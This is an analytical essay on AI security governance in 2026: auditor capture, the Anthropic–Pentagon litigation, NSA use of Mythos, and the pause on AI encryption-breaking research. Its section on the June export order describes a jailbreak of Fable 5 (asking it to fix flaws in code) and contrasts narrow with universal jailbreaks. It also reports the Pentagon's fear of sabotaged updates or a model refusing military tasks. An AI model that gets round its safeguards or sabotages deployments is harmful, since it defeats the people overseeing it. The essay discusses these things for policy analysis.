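An inspector who spends years in one office and depends on its staff for information may come to see problems the way the staff do. This has happened to bank examiners, whom Anthropic chose as the model for auditors at AI companies. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded meetings that she believed showed her colleagues being too deferential to the bank. The recordings became public in 2014.

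Rotation and limits on social contact reduce the danger, though the NRC's seven-year rotation period would be very long in an industry that replaces its main product every few months. OpenAI's program includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

METR's behavior so far is encouraging. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but wrote that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It also disclosed how much Anthropic had redacted. An evaluator captured by the company would probably have kept quiet about both the threshold and the extent of the redactions.

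Problems with auditors' funding and access are harder to fix. METR can risk displeasing a company because it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, as it reported in August. A commercial auditor may be in a weaker position. Accenture, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, is a consulting firm that earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Evaluators who work by invitation also face pressure because the company could decline to invite them back. A law that guaranteed access, as the Atomic Energy Act does for the NRC, would remove much of that pressure.

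### Leaks and trade secrets

Giving auditors access creates more people for spies to bribe and more accounts for hackers to steal. Auditors also have their own security problems. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from METR that gave access to public models. They used it for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed.

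The second attempt failed, and METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. METR (2026) still disclosed both, described them as near misses, and increased its spending on security. A small nonprofit is even less able than a frontier developer to withstand a foreign intelligence service.

The best safeguard is to keep sensitive material off the auditor's own systems. METR's staff use Anthropic's laptops, and OpenAI requires a secure environment on site. An inspector of weight security should also never have permission to copy the weights, since the inspector can get the evidence from logs and tests. The inspector's notes would still be valuable to a spy because they would list security weaknesses. The notes should stay on the company's isolated systems or, if the inspector works for the government, on a classified network.

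Companies also worry that an auditor will pass ideas to a competitor, perhaps unintentionally. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could learn how two rivals train their models. Anthropic can redact details of model architecture from published reports, but evaluators would still remember what they saw. Assigning different people to each company would help, as would a waiting period before an auditor may take a job with a rival. A security inspector needs fewer of these secrets than METR does, because checking who can open a file does not require understanding its contents.

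Auditors may also need secrecy. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation of AI, argues that current methods protect evaluators' privacy particularly poorly, and explores cryptography and special hardware as remedies. In one version, the test runs inside a sealed part of a chip, so the company never sees the questions and the evaluator never sees the weights. An intelligence agency could use such a system to run a classified test on a company's premises. The system would be little use for inspecting logs and badge records, which the inspector has to see.

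### Intelligence officers as inspectors

Wasil and colleagues mention a variant that would place intelligence staff inside the companies. This would bring in the people who know the most about foreign spies, but it would also cause the most distrust. An NSA officer who found a flaw in the company's software would face the same conflict over disclosing it as in the proposed break-in exercises. Employees might stop reporting concerns about colleagues if an intelligence officer read the reports, and foreign customers would have another reason to worry about their privacy.

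A civilian inspector with a security clearance would avoid most of these problems. The inspector could work for the Commerce Department or CISA, receive classified briefings from the NSA and FBI, and have no access to customer data. As with the fusion center, published rules would have to specify which matters go to the FBI.

Such an inspector could also help urgent warnings reach the company faster. In the earlier example of the cooling contractor's stolen login, the NSA could have briefed a cleared inspector within a day or so, and the inspector could have asked the security team to reset the password. An inspector would know the company's systems and, unlike the cleared employees on whom the fusion center would rely, would not be subject to the company's commercial pressures. But the inspector would need the company's help to change a password.

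Some companies may still refuse inspections, both out of distrust and because the government may also be their customer or their opponent in court. Under the present voluntary system, a developer in a dispute with the administration would probably be the last to admit government inspectors, even civilian ones. A law that applied equally to every frontier developer would make an inspection look less like a punishment.

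### Finding qualified people

A good inspector would understand machine learning, computer security and foreign intelligence services, and be willing to work for a government salary. Very few people fit this description, and AI companies can outbid any special government pay scale to hire them. The NRC already has to pay resident inspectors extra to take and keep their posts. According to the agency, they have a separate pay scale and receive relocation and retention incentives.

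However, the program would not need many people. Placing two residents at each of the accord's six companies would take 12 inspectors. If each company also had five important data centers with two residents at each, the total would be 72, about half the NRC's corps. The government could pair an experienced security auditor with a machine learning specialist instead of looking for one person who is both. Banks, cloud providers and the military employ many people who know how to check access logs and supplier accounts.

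Training and supporting auditors would need as much attention as hiring them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* discusses an official audit of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors and reports that most felt properly trained. But one trainee took a course on the wrong type of reactor while the right course was running. Inspectors also lost time to paperwork because their office assistants could work only 10 hours a week. AI systems change much faster than reactors, so an AI auditor's training would go out of date sooner.

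Private money is expanding the pool of evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The spending may draw experts away from government at first, but it will also train people whom a later inspection program could hire. Until then, the government could regularly interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly, as Wasil and colleagues also recommend. A few officials could do this without being stationed at the companies, but they would have to rely on the researchers' accounts of what the logs contain.

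## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its work with the NSA

For most of 2026, Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in court while the NSA, part of that department, was using one of the company's most capable models. They disagreed about what the military may do with AI, not about theft. The dispute matters for protecting models because the defense secretary, who labeled Anthropic a security risk, also shares responsibility for the security partnerships in the June memorandum.

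### A deadline in February

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. The fullest public record of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

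In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email through the winter.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei in person to accept the term by 5 p.m. on February 27. If he did not, the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

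Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have stopped a military supplier from using Claude even for work unrelated to its military contracts, such as payroll.

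The paperwork came afterward, with Michael's four-page risk memo dated March 2 and Hegseth's formal determination dated March 3. Anthropic received the letter on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two laws and two lawsuits

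Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of both on March 9. The first, section 3252, is a 2010 provision that lets the defense secretary keep risky suppliers out of national security systems. Anthropic contested the designation under that law before Lin in California. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review this use of the act.

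Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on March 26. She wrote that nothing in the law supported the "Orwellian notion" of branding a company a saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). Lin (2026) also wrote that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude and switch to another supplier. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon's technology chief responded that the ban still stood. He was partly right, because the designation under the 2018 law was not part of the case before her.

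The D.C. Circuit left that second designation in force on April 8. The judges were reluctant to manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, and weighed that concern against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

By then the president's order and the Pentagon's measures had affected agencies and customers outside the Pentagon. After the president's order, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency had sent Anthropic stop-work orders, and one of the company's partners had switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. More than 100 business customers had sent Anthropic worried questions about the government's actions. Anthropic told the court that all the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

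### Mythos reaches the NSA

On April 7, one day before the D.C. Circuit's order, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected organizations access to its new Mythos model for defensive security work. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the company said Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Kanchwala's *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that about 40 organizations got the first version, Mythos Preview.

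A restricted release gives defenders time to patch their software before attackers get a similar tool. But it also makes stealing the weights more attractive, as tighter checks on customers do. Project Glasswing therefore increased Anthropic's need for the kind of help intelligence agencies can give.

Anthropic had briefed senior officials on Mythos before giving anyone outside the company access. By mid-April, the White House was discussing how agencies might deploy the model while the administration tried to blacklist Anthropic, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Amodei met White House officials on April 17. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said the NSA was already using Mythos Preview.

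In early June, the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. According to TechRepublic, they were teaching officials to use Mythos and building custom applications. Tom's Hardware relayed the newspaper's claim that the work supported attacks on foreign networks, but a Small Wars Journal brief on the same report described the use of Mythos in such attacks as unconfirmed.

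In August, *The New York Times* reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Defense One, which relayed the report, wrote that the NSA had obtained "carveouts" for its work with Anthropic. Their terms are not public. The Pentagon's phase-out period could explain why an office kept using an older version of Claude, but the NSA started using Mythos after the designation, so it probably needed a separate exception.

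Neither newspaper's account, as reported secondhand, describes the NSA helping Anthropic guard its weights in return. The engineers may still have made such help easier, since they presumably have the clearances needed to hear a classified warning. But they may not be the people who could act on it.

### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with added safeguards for general use. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic shut both models off for all customers. The order took effect immediately, as The Free Press Journal noted, and a company would struggle to check the citizenship of millions of users in one evening.

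Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) is the main source for what prompted the order. The letter gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

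Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a few answers, from universal ones, which unlock a broad range of hacking abilities. It had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, a British institute and private firms, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The company expects someone eventually will. It argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, so if the government required every developer to withdraw a model over one, nearly all new releases would stop.

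This argument is persuasive if Anthropic described the flaw correctly, but outsiders cannot check that because the government did not publish its evidence. Officials also had reason to act quickly. If a foreign state had found a way to use Mythos-level hacking skills through an ordinary account, each day's delay could have allowed more break-ins. The government's case is weaker on procedure, because Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence by the time it shut the models off. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set in law.

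The order also hurt the government. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One. The Commerce Department had no apparent reason to cut off NSA staff, who are American, so they probably lost access because Anthropic had shut the model down for everyone. An agency that ran its own copy could have kept using the model, but the copy would have been another set of weights to protect.

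The ban on foreign employees could have weakened security too. If an engineer who monitored access to Mythos 5 was a foreign national, Anthropic may have had to remove that person from the job without notice. Whether this happened is not publicly known. An order meant to keep a model away from foreigners should at least temporarily exempt the people who protect the model.

Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. His letter said that exporting the models no longer required a license, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide by the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026) reported that the company had agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more with the government. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to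 ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. It is hard to tell from these accounts whether Anthropic mainly repaired a flaw or made concessions to get the controls lifted.

Anthropic's relations with the White House had meanwhile improved. After the G7 summit in mid-June, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, and the company and the White House began work on a way to rate the severity of flaws in AI models, RUSI reported. A shared scale could have helped in June by letting both sides assess how serious the jailbreak was before anyone shut the models off. But Trump's remark did not end the Pentagon's designation. Hegseth had declined to reconsider it on June 3, two days before Trump signed the memorandum offering security partnerships to AI companies.

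### The two courts' rulings

Lin gave her final ruling on the section 3252 designation on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on the other designation four weeks later.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Risk that the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
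| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Practical result | The Pentagon cannot enforce this designation or the wider boycott | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar it from defense work |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the Pentagon had changed its reasons. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, the government argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

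The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse military tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deception, which would not cover a supplier that openly states its limits.

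The courts could reach different results because the laws define risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, but the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's main reason for acting. Lin concluded that it was Anthropic's criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

There is evidence for both conclusions. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's conclusion. But the dispute had been in the news for weeks by then, and Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason its risk had grown. The refusal alone would probably have ended the contract, but it is much less clear that a quiet refusal would have led to a boycott announced on social media.

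On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, but three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The government's appeal of Lin's March injunction has been on hold in another appeals court. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes, but other agencies and unrelated businesses can still use it.

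### Who decides how the military uses a model

The government's best argument is that Congress, the courts and elected leaders decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier's terms of service should not add rules that voters cannot change. Otherwise, a military that buys from ten AI companies could have ten different lists of forbidden missions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made this case on practical grounds, objecting to the uncertainty that arises when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

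Michael gave the court the example of a December 2025 meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack cannot wait for a company to respond. The government's concession that nobody can fully inspect AI models also helps its case in one respect, because if tests cannot reveal everything a model might do, a buyer has good reason to care whether it trusts the people who trained it.

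Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows what its product cannot safely do. An aircraft maker can refuse to certify a plane above a certain weight without trying to command the air force. Amodei told the Pentagon that the two limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes." Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

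Anthropic also had little practical power to interfere. It could not see the military's requests, change an installed model or shut it off, so it could enforce the limits only through the contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. After an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

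The engineering argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a technical flaw. But it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, a political judgment on which a company has no special authority. Anthropic can still refuse to sell Claude for surveillance, and the Pentagon is free not to buy it.

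Both sides accepted, and Lin confirmed, that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The principle that no company should have a veto therefore justifies ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of systems that contractors build for the military. It does not justify punishing businesses that use Claude for unrelated work, because that would not give commanders any more control over weapons.

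### Working with an agency that can punish

Anthropic's work with the NSA continued despite the Pentagon's designation, which suggests that cooperation between specialists can survive a dispute between their leaders. But Anthropic had the unusual advantage of owning a model that the NSA wanted badly enough to seek exceptions. A developer whose model was only as good as its rivals' might have lost both the contract and its ties to the agency.

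The government's roles can also conflict without anyone planning it. In the first half of June, the NSA was a Mythos customer, the new memorandum made the agency responsible for helping to protect such models, and the Commerce Department took Mythos 5 offline. RUSI argues that a company already labeled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse when officials ask for access. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how much of Anthropic's later cooperation was voluntary.

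A company in this position has reason to be careful about what it reveals. The Pentagon used the executive's question to a contractor, and Anthropic's remarks in a private negotiation, as evidence that the company was a risk. A report of a break-in or a careless employee would be much more damaging. The June order gives developers a second reason for caution, because Anthropic lost two products over a flaw it considered minor, even after weeks of testing with the government.

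Suppose a model earns $20 million a day, and telling the government about a weakness carries a 5% chance of an 18-day shutdown. The expected cost of disclosure is 0.05 × 18 × $20 million, or $18 million, which gives the company a financial incentive to stay quiet. An NSA warning that prevents a theft could be worth far more, but the company cannot know in advance whether it will get one.

There is no public evidence that Anthropic hid a security problem for this reason, and the company agreed to cooperate more after June. Still, Hersman judged in July that trust between the government and AI companies was "running low", partly because officials had seemed to act punitively. Her proposed fusion center would have a firewall to stop agencies from using a company's reports against it.

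Such a firewall would have to cover buying decisions as well as regulation. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under purchasing laws, so a promise to keep regulators from using a company's reports would not have helped. The firewall would also have to work inside the Defense Department, because the NSA's director answers to the secretary who signed the designation. A developer that distrusted the Pentagon could report a break-in to the FBI instead, but it would still need the NSA for warnings based on intercepted foreign messages.

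## The pause in AI research on breaking encryption

Beginning in summer 2026, VandeHei reported, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption, the scrambling that keeps bank transfers, passwords and military messages private. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

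The administration asked the companies to pause research on breaking encryption, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. Most arrangements between agencies and developers are meant to protect existing models, while a pause keeps a company from producing something that spies would want.

Discoveries of this kind are also harder to guard than model weights. A large model's weights take weeks to copy over a slow connection, but a 1-megabyte mathematical paper takes less than a second. A good mathematician could also memorize the main idea. Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to stop either kind of leak, so a company has to rely on limiting who learns of the discovery.

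### From private talks to public warnings

Nearly everything known about the pause comes from unnamed sources. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all stopped at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November. The Information reported on November 30 that OpenAI had recently paused, though its starting date is less clear. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

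*The New York Times* reported that the NSA also wanted any further research limited to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). If so, the NSA wanted to control the research rather than end it.

On November 16, weeks after its work in the field had reportedly stopped, Anthropic shared other results on encryption with outside cryptographers, and it published them two weeks later. The pause may have covered new experiments but not finished papers, or officials may have agreed to the publication.

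The public learned of the problem over nine days:

- **November 30:** Anthropic published its papers on the newer encryption standards.
- **December 2:** The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to replace their encryption faster. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the move.
- **December 3:** NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, called for a faster transition everywhere.
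- **December 5:** Anthropic and OpenAI described their findings in a joint statement.
- **December 6:** Reuters and Axios reported on the pause and on the government's role.
- **December 8:** The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down.

The government's warnings confused people. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told its own audience to act immediately. Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, lost more than 20% of its value. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a US official was assuring reporters by Saturday that nobody needed to hoard food.

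### What the companies found

In the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published, the companies wrote that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption used to secure internet traffic. These flaws are as old as the encryption methods themselves, because they come from the mathematics behind them, so an ordinary software patch won't remove them. The lasting fix is to switch to encryption based on different mathematics.

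Neither the companies nor the government named the affected methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, examined which methods the NSA's guidance told operators to drop. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Valsorda thought RSA, an older method, might work as a stopgap. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken. The two accounts agree, but no official has confirmed either.

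Cryptographers call a method broken when someone finds an attack that takes significantly fewer steps than the method's designers promised, even if nobody could carry it out. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 10 trillion years. If a new attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. It would need about two weeks if the attack took 2⁸⁰ steps. The government's assurance suggests that the new attacks are still far from practical, but outsiders do not know how far.

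There is still good reason to hurry, because the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If a message must stay secret for 20 years and a practical attack arrives in 10, anyone who records it today will be able to read it 10 years too soon. Changing the encryption next year protects only messages sent after the change. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

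### Anthropic's research on the newer standards

The newer standards are called post-quantum because they should withstand quantum computers, which could solve certain mathematical problems far faster than today's computers. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The companies wrote that their secret findings do not affect these standards.

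Anthropic's published papers, however, are about lattices, and they describe a new quantum attack on the kind of lattices the standards use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of outside cryptographers, found that breaking the standards as people use them takes vastly more computation with this attack than with older ones, which are already far from feasible. The new attack would also need a large quantum computer.

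The attack is important because the number of steps it takes grows more slowly with the size of the problem than the old attack's does. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, and the new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At n = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one 2⁵¹², so the new attack is useless. At n = 4,096, the old attack takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps and the new one only 2¹⁷²⁸. Making the problem larger therefore adds less security than experts had assumed, even though the old attack is still better at the sizes today's standards use.

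The claim that the newer standards remain safe is therefore consistent with Anthropic's own papers, with some reservations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the papers do not break lattice-based encryption, and NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards after assessing the results. But according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon.

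NIST's assurance also seems to cover only the published papers, as Soghoian pointed out. For the secret findings, the public has to rely mainly on the two companies' word. The NSA's conduct supports what they say, because the agency would be unlikely to rush the military's most sensitive systems onto standards it knew were weak.

This is also an argument against a broad pause. Governments and companies are about to spend heavily on moving to the newer standards, so now is the time to look hard for flaws in them, and AI models have just proved useful for this. A serious flaw would be much cheaper to deal with in 2027 than after everyone had switched.

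### The rules under consideration

The NSA has shared proposed rules with the companies, according to Geo News. The rules would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on encryption, limit commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses, and let the NSA see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them.

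Requiring clearances would limit who learned of a discovery, which is sensible when the discovery is easy to take elsewhere. It would mainly disadvantage foreign staff, who normally cannot get clearances. One source told Reuters that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. A company that restricted the research to a small cleared team would also have fewer people to check a difficult proof.

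**Limits on users** are partly in place. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. But a bank testing its own systems may ask a model much the same questions as an attacker. Anyone who stole the weights could also ignore the limits, so the limits depend on keeping the weights secure.

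**A first look** would turn what the companies have already done voluntarily into a standing rule. The NSA could warn operators of military systems early, but an agency that breaks codes would also learn of each weakness before the people who could fix it. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to its government within 48 hours, and Western security experts have warned that Chinese hackers could use the reports. An NSA rule would raise the same suspicion abroad.

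Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that leading companies and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. Their main reason is that foreign researchers would carry on. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters. Anthropic has already lost nearly two months to the pause, one of Reuters' sources said, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

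Those figures probably overstate the loss. The 90-day estimate concerns models' general ability, and a company can keep improving its models at mathematics without working on breaking encryption. That continued progress also means a pause may achieve less than officials hope, because a model that gets better at number theory will probably get better at breaking encryption too, whether or not its developer tests for that ability.

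In the joint statement, OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. A day later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide how companies do such sensitive work. These positions are distinct but compatible, since a company can accept the government's authority and still think the government is about to use it badly.

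### What the NSA denied

On December 8 the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," according to The Straits Times. It added that it was helping the companies defend against spies while "advancing research that improves national security."

The denial is broad but does not contradict the main facts reported in the press. DiMolfetta noted that the NSA did not say whether it had requested a pause. If it had, officials could still argue that the companies stopped their own work, or that research on breaking codes was not an advance in technology. The work could also have continued inside the NSA, or in a small company team under its supervision, which the agency could fairly describe as advancing research.

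The statement also left open whether the pause was over, whether the NSA still wanted the three rules, and what law would allow it to impose them. The agency could have answered the first two questions with little risk, because neither answer would help an attacker. The evidence for a request is much stronger than the evidence against one, since several news organizations reported it separately and Altman publicly defended the government's right to decide.

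### An earlier review of academic papers

The NSA had a similar problem in the 1970s, when university researchers began to invent strong encryption. In 1977, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing such work might break export laws, and MIT temporarily stopped mailing copies of the paper that introduced RSA. The next year, the government put secrecy orders on two encryption inventions but lifted them after protests.

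Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted some control over publication but also a truce. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought academics together with an NSA representative. Early the next year, the group recommended a voluntary review:

1. Researchers would send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication.
2. The NSA would read them promptly and could ask an author to change, delay or withhold a paper, giving reasons as far as secrecy allowed.
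3. An author who disagreed could take the matter to an advisory committee that included outsiders.
4. The author would make the final decision.

George Davida, a computer scientist whose invention had been under one of the secrecy orders, dissented from the group's report. He argued that restraints on publication were unnecessary and would damage research.

Some researchers took part in the review, and the NSA objected to only a few papers. The review faded during the 1980s as the field grew and more of the work took place abroad. Its weakness was plain by 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by one of the company's researchers, Ralph Merkle. John Gilmore, a programmer who had obtained a copy, posted it online, which made the request pointless.

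The old review was much less restrictive than the 2026 pause. The NSA saw finished papers and could not stop the research behind them. Authors knew the procedure, could get a second opinion and were free to publish anyway. The pause has no comparable public procedure.

However, secrecy has a better chance of working now in one respect. In 1980, anyone with mathematical talent could make a discovery, but the recent ones came from unreleased models that only a few companies have. The NSA can talk to all the US companies among them in an afternoon. This advantage will last only until foreign or freely available models catch up.

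### Breaking codes and protecting them

The NSA reads foreign governments' messages and protects its own government's. These missions conflict whenever both sides use the same encryption, because a weakness the agency keeps secret also endangers Americans. According to Wheatley, Soghoian complained to Reuters that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency.

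The NSA has served both missions at once before, helping to protect American data while preserving a way to read other people's. In the 1970s it advised IBM on the design of the Data Encryption Standard, long the main US standard for civilian use. IBM's designers knew of a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and built the standard to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the method secret because it worked against many other codes.

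Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it around 1990, about 16 years after IBM found it. Soghoian is therefore right that nobody can keep mathematics secret forever, but 16 years is a long time in intelligence work. A secret would probably not last nearly as long today. Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests a capable competitor could find them too.

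The NSA acted mostly defensively in December 2026. It told everyone to change their encryption, which made the weaknesses less useful to its own eavesdroppers because foreign governments could read the warning too. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University, calling such a warning "quite rare".

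But the NSA issued its warning only after private companies had learned of the weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. If it did, it left Americans exposed for as long as it thought nobody else would notice. This possibility is a serious objection to the first-look rule, because the NSA might have stayed silent if the companies had not learned of the weaknesses independently.

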